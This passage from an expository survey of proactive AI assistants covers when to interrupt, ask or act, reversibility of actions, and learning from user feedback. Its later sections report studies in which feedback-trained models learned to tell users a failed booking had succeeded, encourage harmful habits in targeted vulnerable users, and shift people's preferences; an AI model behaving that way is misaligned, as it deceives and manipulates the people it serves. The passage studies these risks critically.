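The utilities change with the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action is worse when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises the threshold for acting. A missed need does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which lowers it. Suppose Dana is concentrating, so that an unneeded question is worth only 0.5 to her, while an unneeded calendar entry, created silently, is no worse than before. Asking is then best only between about 0.45 and 0.71. The assistant will leave her alone more often, but it will also act without asking more often, which she may not expect from a program meant to avoid disturbing her.

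LookOut's users could enter their own utilities or just set the two thresholds. The program also did less when it was less sure. If it couldn't tell which day an email referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a 2026 position paper, applies the rule to programming assistants with more options. They can notify, question, draft or stay silent, and the paper treats silence as a deliberate choice.

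All of this requires p to be realistic. An assistant that is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence will act when it should ask. *PRISM* (Fu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) therefore calibrates the probability that the user will accept help, then compares it with a threshold based on the harm done by missed needs and false alarms. On a standard benchmark, it reduced false alarms by about 23% and raised F1 by about 20% compared with strong alternatives.

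### When Gumbo speaks

Horvitz's rule needs someone to supply the utilities, and for years that was a practical obstacle, because nobody can list them for every suggestion an assistant might make. Gumbo, the assistant that Shaikh and colleagues built on the General User Model, gets them from a language model. For each suggestion, the model reads what the system believes about the user and estimates four numbers:

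- p, the probability that the user would find the suggestion useful
- B, the benefit if it is useful
- C_FP, the cost of a false alarm (a false positive)
- C_FN, the cost of a missed need (a false negative)

Speaking has an expected value of pB − (1 − p)C_FP. Silence has an expected value of −p × C_FN, because it costs something only if the user needed the help. Gumbo should speak when

pB − (1 − p)C_FP > −p × C_FN

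Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(B + C_FN + C_FP) > C_FP, and therefore

p > C_FP ÷ (B + C_FN + C_FP)

We can apply this to the two suggestions that Bee, the listening wristband, made after Eadicicco's game night. The scores are again invented.

| Suggestion | B | C_FN | C_FP | Speak if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book movers for October | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30 |
| Remark on her anxiety about the move | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 ÷ 7 ≈ 0.86 |

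If each suggestion had an even chance of being useful, the assistant would mention the movers and keep quiet about the anxiety. A reminder about movers is easy to ignore when it is wrong, whereas a wrong remark about someone's feelings can be unpleasant, and a right one may not help much. (Gumbo scores benefits and costs from 1 to 10, so it could not give a missed need a cost of 0. With a cost of 1, the second threshold would be 0.75.)

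One language model estimates everything from the same beliefs, so a mistaken belief can raise p and lower the threshold at the same time. If the model has wrongly concluded that Eadicicco is anxious, it will overestimate p and probably also how much she would benefit from comfort. With B at 5, C_FN at 3 and C_FP at 3, the threshold for mentioning her anxiety drops from 0.86 to 0.27.

Shaikh and colleagues found that even with this rule, many suggestions sometimes got through in quick succession. Gumbo generates five candidates each time it adds a statement about the user, and it applies the rule to each one separately. But a third interruption within a minute is more annoying than the first. Suppose several suggestions each have a B of 5, a C_FN of 2 and an even chance of being useful. If C_FP, the penalty for a false alarm, is 3, showing one suggestion is worth 2 points more than silence.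 If C_FP rises by 3 with each further suggestion in the same minute, showing the second is worth only 0.5 points more than silence and showing the third is worth 1 point less, but the rule would still allow them all.

The researchers capped suggestions at one a minute. This stops bursts, but it still allows 480 suggestions in an eight-hour day and doesn't make Gumbo more selective when suggestions arrive slowly. A better rule would treat a false alarm as more harmful the more often Gumbo had recently interrupted the user.

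### Whether a question is worth asking

Gumbo's rule only lets it speak or stay silent. One participant said they would have been happier if Gumbo had asked whether they knew PowerPoint before making a suggestion that depended on it. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when such a question is worth asking. REVOIR treats the conversation as an assistance game and starts from an ambiguous request, such as Dana telling her assistant, "Sort out dinner for Friday."

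1. A language model lists what she might mean and gives each possibility a weight according to how well it fits the conversation. Here the weights are 0.5 for booking a restaurant, 0.3 for ordering groceries and 0.2 for telling her father that she is coming.
2. The system estimates the value of acting now. It scores possible actions against each meaning and averages the scores by weight. If the right action is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best choice is to book a restaurant, which is worth 0.5.
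3. It estimates the value of asking. For each meaning, it simulates Dana's answer, updates the weights and finds the best action. If her answer would settle the matter, the action afterwards is worth 1. Subtracting 0.1 for the trouble of reading and answering leaves 0.9.
4. If Dana can correct the assistant afterwards, it also estimates the value of acting and being corrected. Half the time the restaurant is right and she says nothing. Otherwise she objects, which also costs her 0.1, and the assistant then does the right thing. The average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.
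5. It chooses the option with the highest value.

If the assistant has only one chance, it should ask, because 0.9 is more than 0.5. If Dana can easily correct it, it should book the restaurant, because 0.95 is more than 0.9. A question always costs her some effort, but a correction costs her effort only when the assistant is wrong. In this simple case, where either reply settles the matter, acting first is better when

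probability of being wrong × cost of a correction < cost of a question

If the restaurant charges for cancelling, so that a correction costs 0.4, the left side is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is more than 0.1, so the assistant should ask.

The *value of information* is how much the answer to a question is expected to improve the assistant's next decision. Here it is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, before subtracting a penalty for asking. A question can remove a lot of uncertainty and still have no value. If Dana is meeting one of two friends, and both like the same Italian restaurant, the assistant doesn't need to know which friend is coming. In a test with 2,000 ambiguous questions, when the assistant had only one chance to answer, two methods that asked questions to reduce uncertainty scored about as well as REVOIR on correctness, and one scored slightly better. With GPT-5.4-mini, they needed 1.3 to 2.8 times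 as many clarifying questions as REVOIR.

The other test, which was closer to personal assistance, had an assistant prepare meals in a simulated kitchen for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. REVOIR satisfied 59% of preferences for users whose profiles it had seen as examples and 56% for new users, which is the fairer figure. It asked about a fifth as many questions as a model specially trained to ask clarifying questions, which satisfied 44%. Without any examples, REVOIR satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions.

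REVOIR asked fewer questions because it stopped when it estimated that the answers would make no difference, not because of the penalty for asking, which was almost zero in this test. It also kept better track of the answers by updating its estimate of each preference separately. This improved the results substantially, so the gap of 12 to 15 points does not measure the value of well-chosen questions alone.

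Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested whether ordinary models would ask better questions if they reasoned for longer. With more reasoning effort, the models generally asked fewer questions, and their answers improved only slightly and inconsistently. The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether they had understood the request. The tests used small, fast models, and larger ones may behave differently.

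Asking too much is also a problem. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, another 2026 study, found that Mistral Large 3 acted on only 8% of clear instructions and Gemini 3.8 Flash on 23%, although there was nothing left to clarify. Both acted at their usual rate when a tool showed them only part of the records, so their questions seem to have had little to do with missing information.

REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only because it sets up the next one. Its test users were language models, which answer every question and don't get tired of them. The method was fairly robust when the simulated user was inattentive, but a real person who has already answered three questions that morning might turn the assistant off.

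### Choosing the moment

An assistant that stays silent now can still speak later, perhaps with better evidence, but it cannot take back an interruption. *Proactive Service Agents*, a 2026 review, calls this the option value of waiting. Whether to wait or ask depends on what the assistant doesn't know. If it is unsure whether Dana's train will be late, asking her won't help, but waiting might. She is the best person to ask, though, about whether she will be hungry when she arrives. *Vision*, a 2026 paper on uncertainty in proactive assistants, argues that an assistant should decide what to do based on the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount.

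LookOut used a simple model to time its offers. Horvitz measured how long people looked at an email before they opened the scheduling tool themselves. They looked longer at longer messages, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers to match. Gumbo had no such model, and some of its poorer suggestions arrived while people were already finishing the task.

Andrist, Bohus and colleagues (2026), in *Great! The Next Step Is*, a Microsoft study of which Horvitz is also an author, measured timing in detail. They used recordings of people doing practical tasks, such as making a badge or mixing a drink, while wearing a headset that displayed instructions. The original system waited until the person asked for the next step. The researchers marked when each step was actually complete, then tested whether current models could have recognised that moment and moved on unprompted. They used two measures:

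- *Time saved* is the share of the possible saving that the system achieves. If someone finishes a step and asks for the next one 10 seconds later, a system that moves on 1.5 seconds after completion saves 8.5 of those 10 seconds, or 85%.
- *Premature interventions* are cases in which the system would have moved on when the step was not correctly complete, as a share of all steps. This is a third denominator for false alarms, besides the two described earlier in connection with precision and recall.

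The results cover 1,179 steps, which lasted from 3 seconds to nearly 8 minutes.

| Method | Time saved | Premature interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Wait as long as an expert took | 35.8% | 39.6% |
| Wait 10 seconds longer than that | 23.6% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5.4, checking an image every second | 32.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking video every second | 45.3% | 47.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check | 31.9% | 11.0% |

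Gemini with video was the most accurate on individual checks, at 83%, and saved the most time, but it would have moved on wrongly in nearly half the steps. This is probably because the system moves on at the first "yes", and the model had many chances to give a wrong one. If a model wrongly answered "yes" 2% of the time, and its errors were independent, 30 checks would produce at least one error 45% of the time, compared with 6% for three checks. The last method in the table has the model estimate how long the step will take, wait that long and look again, after which it can give the person more time. Requiring two or three consecutive "yes" answers also tended to reduce premature interventions, but could save less time.

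Few of the methods did better than a timer set to the expert's time plus a few seconds, even though the task is much easier than most of what a personal assistant faces. The steps were known in advance, and everyone wanted the next instruction eventually. However, the researchers excluded slower reasoning models, and nobody in the study received an intervention, so the figures don't show how people would have reacted to one.

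Studies with live users suggest that the best moment to offer help depends on what the person is trying to do. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a 2026 field study, recorded 229 unprompted offers to programmers over five days. The programmers were most receptive at natural breaks, such as when they had finished a set of changes and were about to submit it. They dismissed 62% of the offers that came just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing*, also from 2026, one participant pointed out that the end of a sentence may be just punctuation, or it may be the moment when the writer is ready to move on. A program that reacts to every full stop treats both the same way.

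A user's experience with a task also affects whether help is useful. In tests of *Pro²Assist* (2026), an assistant that guides people through practical tasks, 95% of participants rated its timing as acceptable or better. But one participant who already knew the task saw no use in waiting for instructions on a short, simple step.

### Choosing the form

Dana might welcome a reminder on her screen but not the same reminder read aloud in a meeting. In *Sensible Agent*, Lee, Li and colleagues (2025) built an augmented-reality headset assistant that adapts the form of its offers to the situation. If it is very confident and little is at stake, it shows only an icon at the edge of the view. If it has one likely suggestion but needs confirmation, it asks a yes-or-no question. If several things might help, it offers a choice. It also chooses sound, text or both, and lets people answer by voice, gesture,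 gaze or a nod, depending on whether their hands are full or the room is noisy.

The researchers based these choices on a survey in which 40 people described the help they would want in everyday scenes. People chose a list of options half the time in unfamiliar places, yes-or-no questions 48% of the time under time pressure, and icons 40% of the time in social situations. Only 23 of the 240 combinations of a person and an activity, such as one participant's visits to restaurants, showed a consistent preference for one form across different circumstances. A single setting for how the assistant should interrupt would therefore suit most people only some of the time.

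Ten people then compared the system with a voice assistant that they had to address themselves.

| | Sensible Agent | Voice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (out of 100, lower is better) | 20.6 | 43.3 |
| Time per interaction | 28.5 seconds | 16.4 seconds |
| Preference (out of 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |

People preferred Sensible Agent even though the voice assistant was faster, probably because Sensible Agent spared them the effort of thinking of a request and saying it aloud. Unlike the voice assistant, it both made offers without waiting for a request and accepted silent answers, so the study can't show how much each difference contributed. An experimenter also triggered its offers at the right moment, so we can't tell much from the results about how people would rate it if it had to choose the moment itself.

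The subtlest forms had drawbacks. One participant needed three seconds to work out what an icon meant, and five found that selecting an option by looking at it interfered with reading it. The writers in the 2026 study found suggestions unobtrusive when they appeared at the side of the page and faded if ignored, much like the small window in Lumière. But people can easily miss such suggestions, so this form suits an optional idea for a paragraph better than a warning that Dana's train leaves in ten minutes.

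### What can be undone

Help can come at the right moment and still do too little or too much. *HALO* (2026), an evaluation of proactive assistants based on human judgements, examined well-timed help that people had rejected. Of 623 rejected reminders, 53% did too little, and of 312 rejected actions that the assistant had carried out, 76% did too much. In three quarters of the cases where the help did too much, people had accepted a milder form of help that another model offered at the same point. For about 70% of the reminders that did too little, people had accepted another model's reminder at the same point, so a better reminder would have been enough without the assistant taking over the task.

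An assistant can limit excess by preparing an action and leaving the final step to the user. Gumbo is supposed to carry out a suggestion only if doing so has no irreversible side effects, so it may search for places to rent a suit but should not order one. It did even less for a participant who enjoyed planning trips, offering a few honeymoon ideas instead of a full itinerary, and the participant appreciated this.

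*Task-State Governance* (2026) divides actions into those that a program can fully undo, those for which it can only compensate, and those that are irreversible. Applied to Eadicicco's move, the categories might look like this:

| Action | Can the assistant undo it? |
|---|---|
| Search for movers and compare prices | There is nothing to undo |
| Draft an enquiry | Yes, by deleting the draft |
| Send the enquiry | Only in part: it can withdraw the enquiry, but the company has read her address and moving date |
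| Pay a non-refundable deposit | No |

The threshold formula alone does not protect people well against irreversible actions. Gumbo's scale caps costs at 10. If the benefit of booking movers, the cost of missing the need and the cost of a false alarm are all 10, the threshold is 10 ÷ 30 ≈ 0.33. Gumbo would pay the deposit on a one-in-three chance that Eadicicco wanted the booking. A wider scale would help if the model's estimates were reliable, but a firm rule against irreversible actions works even when they are unreliable.

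*Can You Undo It?* (2026) proposes such a rule for AI agents in general. It sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are and, by default, requires the agent to ask before taking any action in the three least reversible classes. The paper warns that an action can do serious harm before anyone compensates for it, and that people may remember a public message after its author deletes it. Some of its claims of reversibility also depend on the system the agent runs in, since a deleted file can be recovered only if someone has kept a copy.

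By REVOIR's reasoning, an assistant should act more readily when its actions are easy to correct, and some agents do. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* repeated some of its tests with a reversible action in place of an irreversible one. In one version, four of 13 agents acted 21 to 44 percentage points more often when the action was reversible. But a correction is easy only if the user knows that there is something to correct. In another version, 12 agents took the reversible action, and 11 of them told the user about the problem in at most half of the runs in which they acted. Many actions are also reversible only for a time. If an assistant reserves a moving van with free cancellation until 7 October and doesn't mention it by then, the user loses the chance to cancel for free.

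## Learning from how the person responds to suggestions

People click on an assistant's suggestions, close them or carry on typing, and these reactions provide feedback without a form, which few people would fill in every time. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) presents Coco, a desktop assistant that uses such reactions to learn when its user wants help.

Coco takes regular screenshots, and a model on the user's own computer decides whether to offer help. If it does, a small pop-up describes the opportunity in a few words, next to a button labelled "Help me with this". The user sees the full suggestion only after clicking. Coco then learns in four steps:

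1. It labels its offers. A click counts as a success. If the user dismisses the pop-up or lets it disappear, the offer counts as a mistake.
2. It looks for needs it missed. If the user asks for help when Coco had predicted no need, its silence counts as a mistake. The model also rereads the record of the user's activity for signs of trouble, such as repeating the same operation, getting stuck or turning to a chatbot. It has to cite at least three observations as evidence, then find the earliest moment at which it could have foreseen the need.
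3. For each mistake, it writes a corrected version of its notes on that moment, with the opposite decision.
4. It uses the corrected examples to change its future behaviour. In one version, Coco edits its own instructions, adding, rewriting or deleting short rules about the user, up to a maximum of 50. In the other, it adjusts a small set of extra weights in the model, a technique called LoRA.

Rewriting the notes can introduce errors if Coco misread the reaction, and those errors may enter its long-term memory, which works much like the General User Model. When the new label is "no", the model's instructions also require it to remove unsupported claims that the user was struggling. If Dana is stuck on a spreadsheet but dismisses an offer because her phone is ringing, Coco could record that she was doing fine.

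### Why dismissals alone lead to silence

Coco has to search for needs it missed because users react only to the suggestions it makes. If it learned from clicks and dismissals alone, only unwanted suggestions would count as mistakes, so it could avoid every counted mistake by making no suggestions. As it made fewer suggestions, it would also get fewer reactions to learn from.

An assistant that learns from reactions to its offers tends to correct overestimates of how much help a person wants, but underestimates can last indefinitely because they can lead it to stop offering. Suppose Dana would like help with 60% of her travel bookings. Her assistant starts with an estimate of 50%, as if it had already seen one acceptance and one dismissal, and offers help as long as the estimate is at least 40%. There is a 40% chance that Dana dismisses the first offer, which lowers the estimate to one in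 three. The assistant then stops offering, so it gets no more reactions that could correct the estimate. If Dana instead wants help with only 20% of her bookings, the assistant will probably offer too much at first, but each extra offer gives her a chance to correct it.

Shao and colleagues acknowledge that signs of struggle suggest opportunities to help but don't confirm that the person wants help. Someone who repeats an operation may be practising it. But if the assistant mistakes this for a struggle and offers help, the user can reject the offer. An assistant could also occasionally offer help it expects the user to reject, to test that expectation, although each test risks an unwanted interruption.

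### Four simulated users

To test Coco without collecting real people's screens, the researchers took recordings of 108 long computer tasks and invented four users. A language model judged, moment by moment, whether each user would want help. The researchers kept a label only if two more runs agreed, and people reviewed the moments labelled "yes". This gave 2,279 labelled moments for training and 1,000 for testing.

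The table shows results for Qwen3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion parameters, when Coco learned by editing its instructions. The last column is calculated from the number of test moments when each user wanted help.

| Simulated user | Moments when help was wanted | F1 before learning | F1 after learning | F1 if it always offered help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands over repetitive work | 42% | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
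| Delegates whole sub-tasks | 81% | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Wants guidance, mainly when stuck | 4% | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.07 |
| Wants occasional drafts to edit | 13% | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| Average | 35% | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.44 |

Before learning, the model rarely spoke and caught 17% of needs. Afterwards it caught 49%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. About half of its offers were unwanted, so the 25% must be the share of moments without a need in which it spoke anyway.

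Nearly all the improvement came from the two users who wanted the most help. Results for the two more reserved users barely changed, and those results are less certain because these users wanted help at only 10 and 30 of the test moments.

An assistant that offered help at every moment would have averaged an F1 of 0.44, close to Coco's 0.48, so much of the gain could have come from speaking more. But that assistant would have raised a false alarm at every moment when the user didn't need help, while Coco did so at a quarter of those moments. Coco's accuracy also rose, from 65% to 78%. Much of this rise could come from learning how much help each user wants overall, rather than when they want it. A rule that always offered help to the user who delegates sub-tasks, and never to the other three, would have been right 81% of the time.

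Learning also beat giving the model the description of each user that the researchers had used to create the labels. With the description, the 9B model's average F1 was 0.39. The two larger models in the test also did better with learning. Examples show the model which moments qualify, which it would otherwise have to work out from a description such as "values automation". The user who wanted drafts was an exception, with an F1 of 0.32 from the description and 0.21 from learning.

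However, this comparison makes learning from reactions look better than it is. During training, Coco received the right decision for every moment and the reason for it, even for moments when it would have stayed silent. A real user's clicks provide much less information. The benchmark therefore shows that good examples can teach a model more than a short description can, but it doesn't show that clicks and dismissals are good enough examples.

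### A week with ten people

Shao and colleagues also had ten people use Coco on their own computers for a week. To protect privacy, they collected only counts of reactions and used them to calculate an approximate F1. A thumbs-up counted as a hit, a rejected or ignored offer as a false alarm, and a request made while Coco was silent as a missed need. The average F1 rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. On the first day, Coco scored zero with six of the ten people because it made no suggestion they found helpful, but all six later received helpful suggestions.

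This score leaves out every need that a participant had but did not mention to Coco, so it can rise even if Coco's suggestions do not improve. For example, a day with three hits, three false alarms and three requests has an F1 of 0.50. If the participant then stops asking Coco for help and nothing else changes, the F1 rises to 0.67. The study also had no comparison group using a version that did not learn, so some of the improvement may come from participants finding out what Coco was good for.

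Because the participants' screen data stayed private, the researchers looked at what Coco had learned from one author's own week with it:

- By day 2, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome, and that technical output usually called for silence.
- By day 5, it offered help when the author was filling in a "TODO", but stayed silent when the author was scrolling through the document to check it.
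- By day 7, it also distinguished between writing missing text, where the author welcomed help, and adding material that the author had already verified and preferred to handle alone.

These rules are more specific than anything most people would enter in a settings menu. But they come from one person, who helped build the system, and the paper doesn't test whether the day 7 rules predicted the author's reactions better than the day 2 rules. Several participants wanted to see more of what Coco had learned and have more control over it. Coco has a screen where users can edit or reject its rules, but the researchers disabled editing during the study so the results would reflect only automatic learning.

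### Starting with general habits

Any assistant that learns only from its own user can start poorly, as Coco did on its first day, and the user may turn it off before it improves. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to give an assistant good general habits before its first use. They had GPT-4.1 simulate a week of daily activities for 1,000 people whose backgrounds were based on US census statistics. Whenever an assistant offered help, the simulated person said whether the offer was appropriate, why, and how they would have liked it.

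This produced about 100,000 examples, which the researchers used to train a model with 3 billion parameters. The model learned to write suitable suggestions and to recognise which of five kinds of preference mattered in a situation: timing, which tasks come first, how much control the user keeps, the assistant's phrasing, and how it adapts to different places and activities.

The main test of timing measured how often the assistant's choice to speak or stay silent matched the simulated user's judgement. The untrained model matched 14% of the time. Training on suitable suggestions alone raised this to 39%, and adding the five kinds of preference raised it to 82%.

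The assistant then adapted to each simulated user using activation steering. When a user rejects a suggestion and explains what they wanted instead, the system compares the model's internal activity as it processes the suggestion and the explanation. It stores the difference and adds it to the model's activity the next time the model writes a suggestion, which makes the new suggestion more like what the user asked for. The stored difference fades if later reactions don't support it. Adapting to each user raised timing accuracy to 88%, so most of the improvement came from the general habits.

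Results improved greatly between 10 and 100 simulated people but not between 100 and 1,000, probably because the extra personas mostly repeated the same preferences. The habits seem to depend partly on which model simulated the users. Timing accuracy was 88% with users simulated by GPT-4.1, which had also produced the training data, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

In one study, 34 people compared two suggestions for the same everyday scene, one from the trained assistant and one from an ordinary assistant, and chose the trained assistant's in 62% of cases. The suggestions were not adapted to the participants, so this is evidence for the general habits. Each participant then had ten interactions with an assistant that adapted to them, one that did not, or one that adapted every other time. Those with the adapting assistant gave higher average ratings for trust and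 satisfaction, but each group had only about 11 people.

### What a dismissal means

Suppose Dana's assistant asks whether to book the 9:15 train for Friday, and she closes the pop-up. The right lesson depends on why she did so:

| Why she closed it | What the assistant should learn |
|---|---|
| She isn't travelling on Friday | Its belief about her plans was wrong |
| She is in a meeting | It should ask again later |
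| She booked the ticket yesterday | The need was real, but the offer came too late |
| She likes choosing trains herself | It should leave this task to her |
| She closed it by accident | Nothing |

If the assistant records only that the offer failed, it will become less likely to offer train tickets, which is right in only some of these cases. It could often find the reason in other evidence, such as her calendar or a booking confirmation, before drawing a lesson from the failed offer.

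An ignored offer is even harder to interpret. Both Coco and the assistant trained on 1,000 personas treat it as a rejection. Xuan and colleagues point out that the person may have been distracted or in company, or may not have found the matter urgent. Here is how much each reaction should change the assistant's belief that Dana wanted an offer, starting from 50%, with invented figures for how often she reacts in each way:

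| Reaction | When she wants the help | When she doesn't | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 45% | 5% | 90% |
| Dismisses it | 5% | 25% | 17% |
| Lets it disappear | 50% | 70% | 42% |

Based on these figures, an ignored offer is only weak evidence against the suggestion, so an assistant that treats it like a dismissal will draw far too strong a conclusion from it.

Edits are more informative, because they show what the person wanted instead. If an assistant drafts an email for Dana and she cuts three paragraphs to two sentences, it can infer that she likes short emails, at least to this person. *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits* (2024) tested learning from edits with a writing assistant. The user's preferences depended on a document's source, which the assistant did not know, so it had to work out from the text which preference applied.

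GPT-4 played the user. The researchers had it first judge whether a draft met the user's preference and edit only those that didn't, because it changed even satisfactory drafts when asked to edit directly. A real person may also edit a good draft, for example because a meeting has moved, and may send a poor one unchanged because they are in a hurry. The assistant gets edits only after it has produced a draft, so it can't learn from them whether the person wanted one.

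A model may not learn much from feedback even when people say what was wrong. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) studied feedback users gave in passing in two collections of real chats. Training on what the feedback said, as well as on whether it was positive or negative, improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones.

### Thanks, silence and unseen results

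People also thank an assistant that has failed them. Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*, tested how this affects a small model that shopped for simulated users and trained itself every night on the day's apparent successes. When the model learned from the true outcomes, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 and stayed there.

Kongsilp then used a separate model to judge success from the users' reactions. The model counted remarks such as "thank you so much for trying" as approval, even when the assistant had bought nothing. In three of five runs, the assistant learned from one to three such failures on the first night. In those runs, it almost stopped buying anything, and its score fell to between 0 and 3.

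An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. When users politely complained or gave up, it mistook this for success 1% of the time, compared with 16% for the earlier version. With the improved judge, four of five runs stayed close to the best possible score for two weeks. But clear verdicts were rare, and by day 60 the scores of those four runs had fallen to between 9 and 22, although they were still learning almost entirely from real successes. Judging reactions strictly can therefore leave an assistant with too little to learn from.

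A user's reaction can't reveal something the user doesn't know. In Kongsilp's test of customer service, customers could not see whether the assistant had actually changed their booking or order. The judge read their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the examples it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the assistant. The same applies to silence after an assistant acts on its own. If Dana's assistant moves a dentist's appointment and she says nothing, her silence is evidence of approval only if she noticed the change. Even then, she may have decided that moving it back was too much trouble.

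Sometimes people find out only later whether a suggestion was good. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to rate conversations with AI systems immediately, then again after a related event such as a purchase or booking. The researchers collected 71 follow-ups over two weeks. Ratings of trust and relevance changed most. When trust changed, it usually fell, often because people had checked the advice elsewhere. The study is small, but it suggests that an assistant trained on immediate reactions could overestimate how useful it is.

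*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations in which an AI system might have weakened people's control over their own beliefs or decisions. Users gave these conversations a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. People may well have been pleased at the time, so the ratings could accurately reflect how they felt and still be a bad guide for training.

### When suggestions change what people want

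One participant in the Coco study was learning new material when Coco offered to write quiz questions about it. She liked the idea and kept using it, and over the next few days Coco got better at offering it. As far as we can tell, Coco's suggestion helped create her wish for quizzes rather than uncovering an existing one, and Coco then learned from that wish as though it had been there all along. The influence was probably good for her, but the same process could work with any suggestion that people come to accept.

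Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, worked out why this matters for training. Standard methods assume that a person has one fixed reward function. If wants change, a system can add up rewards in different ways, including these two:

Approval at the time = sum over steps t of R(action at t; the person's wants at t)

Approval by the original person = sum over steps t of R(action at t; the person's wants at the start)

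In their example, a system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories, and each exposure is scored by what Bob wants at the time. He doesn't want the first one, so it scores −100. But it makes him want more, so each later exposure scores +100. If the interaction lasts more than two steps, a system that maximises the total score will therefore change what Bob wants, even without any intention to manipulate him.

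Judging everything by Bob's original wants removes this incentive, but if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the system will keep showing him conspiracy theories and has no incentive to let him change his mind. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of handling wants that change and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or was too cautious to be practical.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the booking tool failed when the model tried to book a ticket. Users disliked hearing about the error and couldn't see it themselves, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users talked about harmful habits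 such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded it for doing so.

When only 2% of users were vulnerable in this way, the model learned to recognise them from clues in their background and behaved normally with everyone else. This makes the problem hard to find by checking average behaviour. Adding safety examples to the training had little effect. Using other models to filter out harmful conversations helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The researchers designed the simulated feedback to be exploitable, so the results show that such training can produce this behaviour but don't measure how often it occurs in products.

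Later findings are more mixed. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants slightly disliked a chatbot that flattered them more than the ordinary version did, which suggests that their choices would not push companies towards even more flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that the human ratings used in training favoured agreement mainly where agreeing was appropriate, which weakens the general claim that human feedback teaches models to flatter. But neither result rules out the problem Williams and colleagues found, since a small group of users could reward harmful answers without noticeably changing the average.

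Experiments with people have also found that AI systems can influence them, at least briefly. In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026), 200 Americans gave advice on real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which were told not to recommend anything, while others read a fixed text written by AI. Those who had a conversation then gave more weight to personal success and freedom, relative to values concerning other people. The effect was small to moderate and had disappeared by the next task. It is unclear whether daily use of an assistant would make such shifts last.

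*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a language model about relationships on five consecutive days. Their views of the AI, such as how close they felt to it, changed mainly because they kept using it, whether or not it knew anything about them. Personalisation did affect how they sought advice and shared information. This suggests that frequent contact may matter as much for a proactive assistant as accurate knowledge of the user.

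Some preferences seem fairly stable. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 92% of participants still agreed with what they had written two years earlier about how they wanted AI to behave, although many now used it much more. But the researchers showed participants their old statements, and people may readily agree with something they know they wrote. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) argues that people's goals can change considerably over months, while most methods for training language models still assume fixed preferences.

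An assistant can also change what people choose without changing what they want. In *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025), AI agents made choices on behalf of users, and those choices were less distinctive than the users' own preferences. The effect was small, and personalising the agents reduced it by more than half. But if an assistant treats the choices it made for Dana as evidence of her taste, it will gradually infer that her taste is more ordinary than it is. It could avoid some of this error by giving less weight to choices it suggested.

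The risk is greater when the company behind an assistant gains from particular choices. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for what happens when a system gradually moves people towards its own objectives while appearing to serve their wishes. If Dana's assistant often suggests ready meals from a shop that pays for the placement, she may come to like them, and her purchases will then look like ordinary evidence of what she wants.

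*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting both the total shift a system may cause in someone's preferences and the size of any single shift. It measures these shifts against how the person's preferences would have developed under a baseline system. This leaves room for natural change, but nobody can observe how one person's tastes would have developed otherwise. Developers could compare people who received a kind of suggestion with people who did not, but this would show only whether the suggestion changes people on average, not whether Dana would have come to like ready meals anyway.

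## How far expressed preferences differ from anticipated ones

Dana set her assistant to suggest home cooking on Fridays, then ordered pizza on eight Fridays out of ten. Predictions of her dinner based on the setting will usually differ from predictions based on her orders. Three studies from 2026 test how well people's descriptions of their preferences match what they later choose or reward. In two, choices were a better guide than descriptions, but only by a few percentage points. In the third, neither improved predictions much.

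### Instructions against past choices

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, used choices between lotteries, each of which offers prizes with stated chances of winning. Their 267 participants, all adults in the United States, went through four steps:

1. They chose between two lotteries 13 times.
2. They wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. They could look back at their choices, and had to spend at least a minute on this.
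3. They decided whether an AI should act on their choices or on their instructions.
4. They made 13 new choices between similar lotteries, without knowing that the researchers would compare these with the AI's predictions.

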